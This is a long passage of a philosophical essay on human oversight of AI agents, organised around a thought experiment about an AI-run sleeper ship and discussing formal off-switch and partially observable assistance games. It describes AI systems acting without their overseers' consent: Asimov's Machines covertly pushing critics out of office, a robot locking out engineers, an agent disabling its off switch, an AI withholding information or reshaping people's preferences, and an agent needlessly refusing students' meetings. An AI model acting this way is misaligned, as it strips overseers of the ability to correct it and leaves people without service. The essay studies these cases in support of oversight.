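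The figurehead case is less simple because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and allow those of designers or legislators to count. The ship doesn't track the figureheads' reasons, and they fail half of the tracing condition because they are wrong about what the wheel does. But a ship that doesn't respond to the people on its bridge and reliably follows the instructions of a company on Earth could still be under meaningful human control by that company.

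The shipowner meets the tracking condition if her orders change the course. To meet the tracing condition, she must do more than name a port. She can stay off the bridge, but she has to know enough about the ship to understand what she is ordering it to do. If she knows nothing about it, and the engineers who do think its use is her responsibility, they are in the same position as the commander and the programmers.

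None of this makes her a good owner, since even a pirate can be a shipowner in the full sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason.

### Agents that act for weeks

A weapon fires at a particular moment, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of small actions that matter only in combination. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adapts the account to such agents. Its example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. At thirty an hour, day and night, that is about 5,000 messages a week, and approving each one would defeat the purpose of having a secretary.

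Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares deeply about supervising students and would be appalled, but no single refusal would have shown her the problem. Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, from distal reasons, the plans, values and commitments behind many actions. An agent can respond to every proximal reason and still miss the distal ones, as a ship would if it avoided every asteroid but flew to the wrong planet.

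One proposal is that people state their distal reasons in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and hand the decision to a person. After the agent has acted, the person reads the record for patterns, finds what the agenda left out, and revises it. For example, a research leader may not think to write down that students come first until she sees what the agent does without that instruction.

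For this to work, the technology must allow the agenda to include reasons and exceptions as well as rules. The person inspecting the record must be able to read it, which nobody could do with a million machine-readable justifications. Revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect what it does next. The log database on the sleeping ship would be inadequate even with a few people awake, because thousands of agents each write down every thought, which is more than those people could read.

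A person who oversees an agent in this way can delegate nearly all of the work, but must still explain how it went and answer for any harm within the scope of their role, even if they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish this duty from blame. The group leader owes an explanation to the student her agent turned away, though she may be able to show that she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. If the agenda was sound and the agent failed to follow it, the agent's provider must answer too.

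Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which looks good to a regulator and changes nothing. They reply that a careful reader could spot the difference, but this only partly solves the problem, since somebody still has to do the reading. They also think that if the technology cannot yet meet their conditions for high-risk agents, people should postpone using the agents rather than relax the conditions. That rule is sensible before departure but offers little to passengers already in deep space.

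### The case for AI that accepts correction

The view depends on machines that follow instructions and let people change those instructions. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano argued for this kind of AI, which would help people work out whether they had built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing and remain in effective control.

An AI that accepts correction is appealing because its makers can find and repair mistakes instead of having to get everything right at the start. If they gave a powerful AI a fixed set of values, they would have to choose the right ones, since the AI might resist any later change. Christiano also argued that a correctable AI, if it is close enough to what its makers want, would help them bring it closer still, which would leave them more room for error in the initial design.

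This depends on starting close enough, and on people noticing what needs correcting. An obedient AI also does nothing to improve a bad owner's intentions. Defenders of obedient AI can reply that an AI with fixed values of its own would carry the same risk if its makers were bad or mistaken, and that nobody could then correct it.

An older doubt is whether very capable machines can be obedient at all. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared the problem to that of a slaveholder who wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient. Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible, and he suspected that many clever Greek slaves had really run the lives of their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison may mislead, because slavery violates the slave's own interests,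 and an engineer could try to build a machine with no such conflict. But a Roman master could also have lost control to an entirely loyal slave by taking his advice on everything. Whether real AI systems follow their instructions is an empirical question.

### Supervision as the work that remains

Even obedient machines need competent people to instruct them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society.

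Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much of the manual labour and people moved on to running and monitoring the machines. They expect that as AI takes over mental tasks, more and more human work will similarly consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and predicts that for labour, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same." On this view, people become shipowners gradually and have time to learn the job.

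*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could still rely on their brains, and the writer asks what the brain would have left to do if machines replaced it too. One answer is that the owner's role never depended mainly on her intelligence. She decides where the ship goes because it is her ship, even if the captain is cleverer. This addresses who may give orders, but supervision does take intelligence. An owner who can't follow the captain's report can't tell whether her orders were good.

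*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the claim that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because slow change would give people more time to develop ways of supervising AI but would not show that adequate ways exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where supervisors can check the work with less effort than it would take to do it, and weakest where checking requires as much understanding as the work itself.

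### What a sound mandate contains

An owner also needs to know what to put in her instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes rules for handing tasks to AI agents in future networks, where agents may hand parts of those tasks to other agents.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that instructions define an agent's role, the resources it may use and how much freedom it has to set its own sub-goals before it begins. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that power shrinks with each delegation. The sleeping ship does the reverse when it promotes an Operator and lifts the limits on its power. Tomašev and colleagues also want people to delegate only what somebody can verify. If a result would be too vague or take too many resources to check, they recommend splitting the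 task into smaller pieces until each piece can be checked. This might work fairly well for "Design a computing tower" but not for "Make the human race flourish".

The owner and the agent should agree in advance how often the agent reports and what the owner may inspect. Long chains of agents make this difficult, because an owner who deals with the captain can't watch every Operator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the one below it and send a signed report upwards, while an outside party certifies that those checks are sound. Without the outside party, the owner would be relying on the same chain of assumptions that let the sleeping ship's Operator start work on the tower.

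More reports do not always help, because people who are constantly asked for approval may start giving it without thought. The framework therefore reserves the demanding checks for uncertain or important decisions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a person can otherwise keep "nominal authority" and serve mainly to take the blame.

Finally, the owner needs the power to recall an agent and replace it in the middle of a task. If an agent behaves suspiciously, its permissions should lapse at once along the whole chain. Agents should ask for explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible. In a long chain, an agent may also have to stop and ask the human at the top for fresh authority, unless it accepts full liability for everything the agents below it do. On a ship whose machines own nothing, accepting liability would mean little, so the agents would have to ask.

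### Orders that go stale

An order may be right when it is given and wrong a year later. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The machine does what its owner asked throughout, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Chin and colleagues made a related point by including the ability to reset goals in their definition of control.

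Defenders of the view can reply that the owner should give more than one order. Baum and colleagues include this in their account, with reviews ranging from a quick check during a task to a complete rethink when the person's circumstances change. The bottle manufacturer, for example, needed to read a sales report every month.

The reply works only if the reviews keep pace with the machines. Wiener worried that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished, when their criticism would come too late. He compared such people to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Someone with a working off switch may be just as helpless without the information to know when to use it. This objection applies to passengers who sleep for a century between reviews, unless something wakes them sooner.

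### Orders that leave the choice open

An order such as SP1, to act for human flourishing, can stay in force for the whole voyage and still constrain the machines very little. Even while following this human rule, they make the most important choice by judging what counts as flourishing.

Making the order narrower creates a different problem, because a narrow order can leave out things the passengers care about. Wiener retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also imagined a machine trained on a war game whose scoring left out what the country cared about, so that the machine might win on points even if the country was lost. He advised anyone using a machine that they cannot easily interrupt to make sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." If the passengers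 replaced SP1 with a limit on deaths in stasis, the ship could stay within that limit and neglect everything else about them.

The best reply is that an owner can give the reasons behind an order, say which aims matter more, and require the agents to ask when the answer is unclear, so she need not choose between a vague order and a complete one. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query a request that is technically permissible but ambiguous in context, because a small misreading near the top of a long chain of agents can otherwise spread to those below.

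But an agent that decides for itself when to ask is still interpreting its orders. The Operator in the thought experiment had doubts about the tower and talked itself out of them. The owner therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on an agent's judgement. For example, the ship might halt any project that would raise its computing power by more than 1 per cent until a person had approved it. Such triggers cover the dangers somebody anticipated. For the others, the owner has to inspect how the agents have interpreted her orders and be willing to say that she meant something else.

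### Orders that no one can take back

Suppose the colonists choose a planet and lock the course, so that neither they nor the machines can ever change it. The ship then obeys them perfectly. They could fairly defend the decision to lock the course as an act of control, since people sometimes bind themselves to guard against panic or mutiny. But nothing they learn or decide afterwards can affect where they go, so they have nothing left to oversee.

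A defender of binding instructions can accept this, because an owner whose instructions bind the ship can also tell it to stop. But the right to withdraw then has to work in practice. Baum and colleagues require changes to take effect quickly, and would not count a right to amend the agenda if each amendment took so long that the agent had already moved on. Tomašev and colleagues would let users withdraw consent at any time, subject to the terms of the agreement and possible exit penalties, but a passenger who withdrew in deep space might die.

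Some actions also can't be undone by a later order. Once the ship has burned half its fuel to change course, it may be unable to return home even if the owner orders it to. She has to be able to refuse before the burn, with enough time and information to decide.

### Telling an owner from a figurehead

Binding instructions are oversight enough only if the ship's course depends on them. An owner can test this by ordering something the agents had no plan to do, such as a week's detour, and then checking the ship's position with an instrument they don't control. If she were only a figurehead, the agents would acknowledge the order and keep to their own course. A successful detour would not prove much about larger orders, since the agents could accept a week's delay and still ignore her choice of destination. She would learn more by cancelling a project the agents have put a lot of work into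 and sending an outside inspector to see whether they have stopped.

Even if a passenger's orders bind every agent, she can oversee the voyage only if she also understands the ship well enough to know what she is ordering, and receives bad news while she can still act on it. If she sleeps, someone with her authority and knowledge has to stay awake, or the ship has to wake her before it does anything she could not undo.

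All this is hard even for one owner, and the 3.4 billion passengers would also need a way to agree on their orders. Baum and colleagues leave aside shared oversight and limit their account to a single person overseeing one or more agents.

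## The view that a good voyage matters more than who steers

Several billion passengers might never agree on their orders, and some of the orders they did agree on might be foolish. On the third view, this needn't trouble them much. Ferry passengers want to arrive safely and in reasonable comfort. They don't ask to steer, and they would be alarmed if the captain put the route to a vote.

The case for this view is strongest when lives depend on the steering. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship has a 90 per cent chance of arriving if people steer it and a 99 per cent chance if the machines do. With 3.4 billion people aboard, letting people steer would mean about 306 million more deaths on average. Anyone who insists on steering risks everyone else's life and gets little in return, since one vote among 3.4 billion almost never changes the course. Human control doesn't guarantee decent treatment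 either, as people who have lived under a dictator know.

### Plato's shipowner

Plato argued for skilled steering in Book 6 of *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. After Socrates claims that philosophers should rule, his companion Adeimantus objects that people who study philosophy for long mostly turn out strange or useless. Socrates answers with a parable about a ship. Its owner (some translations call him the captain) is bigger and stronger than anyone in the crew, but he is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about navigation.

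The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They crowd round the owner and beg for the helm, and if he prefers somebody else, they kill their rivals or throw them overboard. Then they stupefy him with drink or a drug, take over the ship and feast on its stores. A true pilot must study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but these sailors would call him a useless star-gazer.

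Readers usually take the owner to stand for the people. Socrates compares the politicians of his day to the sailors, and compares philosophers to the true pilot, who is useless only because nobody will use him. He says a pilot shouldn't have to beg sailors to obey him. Sick people, rich or poor, go to the physician's door, and people who need governing should likewise go to someone who can govern. If the machines are the best navigators aboard, the passengers would be silly to insist on steering out of pride.

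But the sailors also claim to be pilots, and they give that title to whoever is cleverest at helping them take the ship from its owner. The owner knows too little to tell a navigator from a man who wants the ship's stores, and once he is drugged he can't even try. Anyone who can pass for an expert can therefore use the argument for rule by experts. In the parable, the man with the skill is not one of those who drug the owner, whereas the machines on the sleeping ship both navigate better than any passenger could and keep the passengers unconscious.

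A navigator's training also covers how to reach a port but not which port to choose. Plato's answer is that his philosophers know what is truly good and just, so they can choose the destination too. That is a lot to claim for any person, and anyone who claims it for a machine needs some evidence that the machine knows what is good for its passengers.

### Two stories by Isaac Asimov

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Reason" (1941), a robot called QT-1 takes over a space station that beams solar power to Earth, and runs it well. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assembled QT-1 to manage the station, but the robot refuses to believe that such feeble creatures made it. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a university teaching page on the story, quotes QT-1 as saying that "a chain of valid reasoning can end only with the determination of truth." QT-1's own reasoning leads it to worship the station's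 power converter as the Master. It converts the other robots and shuts the engineers out of the control room.

Then an electron storm threatens to knock the beam off target, which could burn a large area of Earth. QT-1 holds the beam steady throughout. The engineers conclude that QT-1 is still obeying the laws built into every robot, whatever it believes about the Master. The first of those laws forbids harming people. They leave it in charge and go home when their replacement arrives.

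Their decision is fairly reasonable, but they had advantages that a sleeping passenger lacks. They knew that good work meant keeping the beam on target, and they could check the readings afterwards. They also knew which laws the robot's makers had built in. The robot's own case for being in charge is much weaker, because even the best navigator aboard may have no right to the ship. As *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* points out, the robot assumes that being superior to the engineers entitles it to give them orders.

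In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov applied the idea to the whole world. Machines calculate how to run the economy, and human officials take their advice but believe that they themselves are in charge. The head of the world government notices small faults that shouldn't occur, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule, and suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their advice. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines expected this and allowed for it. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they are causing minor losses that push their opponents out of influential jobs. They don't explain this to anybody because the explanation itself would do harm.

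The officials are figureheads, and Calvin thinks people should be glad of it. In her view, humanity never controlled its future anyway, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand, and the Machines will at least prevent wars. Cowen makes much the same point when he asks when humans were ever in control. But the Machines are worse in one respect, because people who object to them lose their posts and never learn why, while economic forces ruined plenty of people without singling out critics.

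Asimov also stipulates that the Machines care about people, by writing laws that make them care. His readers can therefore be sure of the thing a real passenger would most want to know.

### A life with nothing to steer

Even a safe and comfortable passenger might find life empty with nothing important left to decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by imagining a world where AI development has gone well and machines can do everything better than people. Paid work disappears first, and then other activities lose their practical point, perhaps even much of raising children.

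Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals as players do in a game, and take part in traditions that need human participants. None of this requires steering the ship. Passengers who missed steering could race dinghies on an indoor lake, and the race would matter to them even though nobody's survival depended on it. But the book mostly assumes that the machines are safe and well governed, so it supports the claim that a good voyage without steering is possible, not that passengers should expect one.

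In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) questions the assumption that people should always want as much control over AI as they can get. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops immediately in traffic. A ship that obeyed every order from a frightened passenger would be dangerous in the same way.

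Some control is also wrong in itself, such as one adult's complete control over another. If robots were persons, complete control over them would be wrong too. Nyholm doubts that they will become persons, but he thinks that controlling a very humanlike robot could still be distasteful because of what it symbolises. This has little bearing on the ship, whose agents don't look human. (If the Operators did turn out to be persons, a rule that ends most of them within a minute would be hard to defend, whoever was steering.)

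The other half of Nyholm's argument counts against the third view. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, as a virtue or as part of human dignity, and Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment among the capabilities a dignified life requires. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems are extensions of the people or organisations who use them. Control over such a system would then be a kind of self-control, and losing it would be a little like losing control of one's car while drunk. The ship is easy to see as an extension of its passengers, since it carries everyone they know and everything they will live on. If it is, they have a reason to want control even if the machines would bring them to the same planet.

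Chin and colleagues don't think people need direct control over AI systems, because people care about getting what they want. A farmer with good control of his fields will still go hungry after a great harvest if he can't cook. But a benevolent ship that achieved its passengers' goals for them would still fall short of Chin and colleagues' definition if it left the passengers no way to choose new goals.

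### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives another reason to care who steers, even on a voyage that goes perfectly. In his view, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning in ways the other doesn't control. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. By the same reasoning, people with a kind master are unfree even if the master never gives them an unwelcome order.

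*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) examines how the philosopher Robert Sparrow has used this idea against "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is well disposed towards people. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said people would want to be "the family pet". Sparrow thinks this would be bad. A superintelligent AI might ask people what they wanted and do it, but they could not remove it if it stopped, whereas citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort.

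Luck compares developing such an AI to boarding a plane. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and likely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that ended safely after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. Likewise, if life as a well-kept pet is bad, people shouldn't build the AI at all, and if it is good, they still need to know how likely it is.

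Luck then puts God in the AI's place. God could also interfere in people's choices without being under their control, however good his intentions, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who wants a perfectly good God to exist has to reject one of the argument's steps.

This shows that the argument has an unwelcome conclusion, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a consistent follower of Pettit could accept that conclusion. The comparison with God is also weakest on what matters most to passengers, which is whether the kindness will last. Luck uses an account of God on which perfect goodness follows from knowing everything and being perfectly free, so God's kindness can never lapse. Nothing similar guarantees that the ship's captains will be kind. They change, and even passengers who trusted one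 captain could only hope that the next would be as kind.

A voyage can also go wrong in ways other than domination. If a passenger had to choose between a kind master who would almost certainly deliver everyone safely and a ship that the passengers would control and probably wreck, it would be sensible to choose the master. Pettit's argument gives passengers a strong reason to become shipowners if they can do so safely, but it doesn't show that they should accept a much worse voyage in order to own the ship.

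### Pleasant dreams

Comfort may be worth less than it seems. The simulations that keep the 3.4 billion sleepers comfortable are a version of the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His machine stimulates people's brains so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

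People who refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine may do so partly because they want to keep the lives they already have. The sleepers have no lives to return to, because Earth can no longer support them, and they might wake to a bare steel deck with nothing to do for decades. For some of them, the simulation may well be the better option. But Nozick's customers choose their experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose again, and the sleepers did neither. Even a sleeper who would gladly have plugged in has a complaint against whoever plugged them in without asking.

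The sleepers' contentment is also useless as evidence that the voyage is going well, because the simulation would keep them just as content if the ship were heading into a star. It could even include a bridge where a sleeper gives orders and sees the stars move in response, with no way of finding out that the orders don't steer the real ship.

### A voyage nobody agreed to

The machines could be said to have rescued their passengers, though at least some passengers would probably have refused to go, because AI had ruined the planet and some people had died resisting it. The argument for calling it a rescue is that most people would presumably agree to leave a planet that was about to kill them, just as a surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim without consent because the victim would almost certainly agree.

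Even in a real rescue, acting without consent is excusable only while asking is impossible. Once a patient is stable, the surgeon has to wake them and discuss what happens next. If the ship can wake anybody, it could wake a few thousand passengers and ask whether they want to go on, and its failure to do so gets harder to excuse every year.

Governments can be legitimate even though nobody consents to the country they are born in, as a defender of the ship might point out. But people who never agreed to their government may still be able to vote against it or move abroad, and the sleepers can't do either.

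The mild version of the hold case, in which the colonists enter the hold willingly, is much easier to defend. The colonists are like Plato's patient, who goes to the physician's door. But their consent covers only the voyage described to them, and over two centuries the machines may have to decide many things that nobody described.

### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away their capacity to build a flourishing life, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. In these terms, the view that a good voyage matters more than who steers is that people should fear incapacitation far more than the other two. Bales mostly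 leaves open how bad each one is, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

Power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and it serves their careers and wellbeing. Defenders of the third view would like the ship's power over its passengers to be like the coach's. It might be for colonists who chose the voyage, but it isn't for the 3.4 billion, because they never agreed to it.

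Good treatment alone may not make the AI's power over its passengers legitimate. In Bales's view, power that happens to benefit people still dominates them if its holder isn't using it for their benefit. So an AI that kept its passengers healthy only because it needed them for experiments would dominate them, even if they never came to harm.

People can flourish without any say in the larger decisions. Bales describes a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. On the ship, passengers would similarly run their own schools, gardens and elections on their deck while the machines choose the course. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, and many people might accept such an arrangement.

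Such an arrangement would be less secure on a ship, because whoever controls the reactor also decides whether the gardens get light. In Bales's scenario, the AI systems leave people alone either because the systems have some concern for them or because people have weapons and could retaliate. The passengers have no weapons, so they would depend entirely on the AI systems' concern.

### What the ship has to know

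Even sincere concern would not be enough if the AI running the ship misunderstood what its passengers want. King Midas, whose story Nyholm retells, got exactly what he wished for, but he discovered his mistake when his food turned to gold. The sleeping passengers might never discover that the AI had the wrong idea of human flourishing.

The ship could try to learn what its passengers want from how they react. Plato shows the weakness of this method in the same book as his parable, where a keeper studies a great beast until he knows what soothes and enrages it. The keeper then calls whatever pleases the beast good and whatever annoys it bad, without knowing anything about good or bad. A ship that learned this way might become excellent at keeping its passengers quiet. The ship could instead rely on its own idea of what is good for them. Luck quotes Pettit's description of this as paternalism,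 which means imposing one's own interpretation of another person's interests and discounting that person's interpretation.

The machines could also change what the passengers want. Bales mentions that AI systems might gain influence by shaping people's preferences and beliefs, and a ship that runs its passengers' dreams could do this unusually easily. After enough years of suitable dreams, the passengers might want exactly the voyage they were getting, and the ship would be right about their wishes only because it had produced them.

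The passengers' earlier wishes aren't a safe guide either, since they can become outdated, as any order can. An AI that wanted to give them a good voyage would have to allow that it might be wrong about them. That gives it a reason to wake some of them and ask, and formal models of a loyal AI can help show how strong that reason is.

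## Whether a loyal ship would still consult its passengers

A loyal AI running a ship wants exactly what its passengers want, but it may be unsure what that is, and it may know a great deal about the voyage that they don't. Researchers study this kind of AI with small mathematical games in which a person and an AI share one payoff, and the AI either acts alone or defers, meaning it waits for the person to decide. Loyalty guarantees less deference than one might hope, because a loyal AI defers only when it expects the person's decision to improve the shared payoff.

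### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a single encounter between a robot and a human who can turn it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot acts without consulting the human, the payoff is U. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. It can also announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed, with a payoff of U, or switches it off, with a payoff of 0.

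A rational human who knows what she wants will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. Its gain over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The robot could lose a benefit by switching itself off or risk harm by acting regardless. Neither the lost benefit nor the risked harm can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either option. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

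Suppose the ship is considering a detour to another planet. It is 90 per cent sure that the passengers would value the detour at +10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they would value it at −40. If the ship goes without asking, the average payoff is 5. If it asks, the passengers veto the detour in the bad case, which makes that payoff 0 and raises the average to 9. Asking is therefore worth 4, even though the ship was already fairly confident that the passengers would approve.

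A loyal ship would consult its passengers only if it treated their decision as evidence. The robot in the off-switch game lets a person stop it because being stopped probably means it was about to do harm. If the switch went off at random, the robot could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better option itself, whether that was acting or shutting down.

### Passengers who make mistakes

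The evidence is weaker if the person often makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

If the passengers in the detour example give the wrong answer with probability ε, asking them yields 9 − 13ε, which beats going ahead only if they are wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time. If the ship is 99 per cent sure instead of 90, asking is better only if they are wrong less than about 4 per cent of the time. The more confident a loyal ship is that it knows what its passengers want, the more reliable their judgement has to be before it will consult them, and a ship with no doubts would defer only to passengers who never made a mistake.

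Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

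An engineer could try to get the AI to defer by making it very unsure of itself. But an AI with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options. A ship with no idea what its passengers wanted would have to wake them for every decision. Overconfidence is more dangerous. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's finding that an AI with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. A ship that wrongly assumed its adult passengers reasoned like toddlers might never consult them, even if it were perfectly loyal.

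The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The passengers' dreams give the sleeping ship such a source. It could offer them a thousand imaginary planets, note which ones they chose, and conclude that it did not need to wake anyone.

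### The File Deletion Game

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This is seldom true of people and powerful AI systems, and certainly not of passengers in a hold. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the rational human but lets each side see only part of the situation.

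In the main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code made for 1.0 or modern code made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them the payoff shown, and not running it gives 0.

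| The user sees | The assistant sees legacy code | The assistant sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. Users with version 1.0 would get −1 on average, so they refuse and get 0. Users with version 2.0 would get +2 on average, so they agree. Half the users have each version, so the average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The legacy half of the table contributes (3 − 1)/4, or 1/2. When the assistant waits, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, which contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well, so a loyal assistant will sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational user.

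In one case out of four, the assistant will also do something she would have stopped: it runs legacy code on version 2.0, and she loses 1. She would still accept the arrangement in advance, because she learns something both when the assistant asks and when it stays silent, whereas she would learn nothing from being asked if it asked about everything.

### What the sleepers know

Garber and colleagues call one side's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the other side already knows about the situation. They prove in Proposition 4.3 that if the AI's observations are redundant, some optimal policy has the AI always wait, and if the human's observations are redundant, some optimal policy has the AI never wait. Each result requires one side to know whatever the other knows, but not to know everything about the situation.

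The sleepers' observations are redundant, as the second half of the proposition requires, only if they know nothing relevant that the ship doesn't, including their own wishes. The ship can see the stars, the reactor and the hull, and the sleepers can't. But the situation in these games includes everything that affects the payoff, and the payoff depends on what the passengers want. In the original off-switch game, the human's only private information is her own preferences.

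That is a lot for any ship to know. It may have excellent data on a planet's gravity without knowing whether a particular colonist would accept heavier gravity to live near her sister, or would rather risk dying on arrival than sleep for another century. Unless the ship has learned such preferences some other way, the proposition does not justify leaving everyone asleep.

Even where the human's observations are redundant, the proposition shows only that some optimal policy never waits. An AI could get the same payoff by asking for permission exactly when it already knew the answer should be yes, provided the human always said yes. The ship would seem well run and the AI would politely ask the passengers for permission, but they would be figureheads.

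Letting the ship and its passengers talk doesn't settle who should decide either. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers to her. If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. So with full communication both ways, a ship that listens to its passengers and then decides does as well as one that briefs them and obeys, though only the second gives them oversight.

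### Better-informed people may hear less from the AI

Giving people more information to fix the problem can make the AI ask less often, as Garber and colleagues show in another variant of the game. The operating system now has three possible versions and the code has two possible types, A and B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
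| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The pair does best when the assistant always waits and the user refuses if she sees a 1 and agrees if she sees a 2, which gives a payoff of 1.

Then she learns to read the full version number. If the assistant still asked every time, the payoff would rise to 7/6. But it can reach 4/3 if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. When the assistant asks, she knows the code is type B, and she can now use that fact because she can tell the version it would crash from the version it would suit. The assistant consults her half as often, even though she is better informed, and she is better off.

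More information never lowers the best payoff the human and the AI can reach together, but it can make the AI defer either more or less. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In one family of examples, letting the AI send one extra message takes it from always waiting for the human to almost never waiting. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice, so their examples don't show that informing passengers would usually make a ship defer less. They do mean that the number of questions a ship asks is a poor measure of how much say its passengers have.

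All this assumes a user who draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what the AI's choice to ask implies. They think this user is more realistic, because in experiments people who can't agree on a plan beforehand tend to reason only a step or two ahead about each other. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so a loyal AI could have a reason to keep her less informed.

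### Hiding things from people for their own good

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, find three reasons for an AI to interfere with a human's observations even when it shares the human's goals completely. An AI interferes if it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff.

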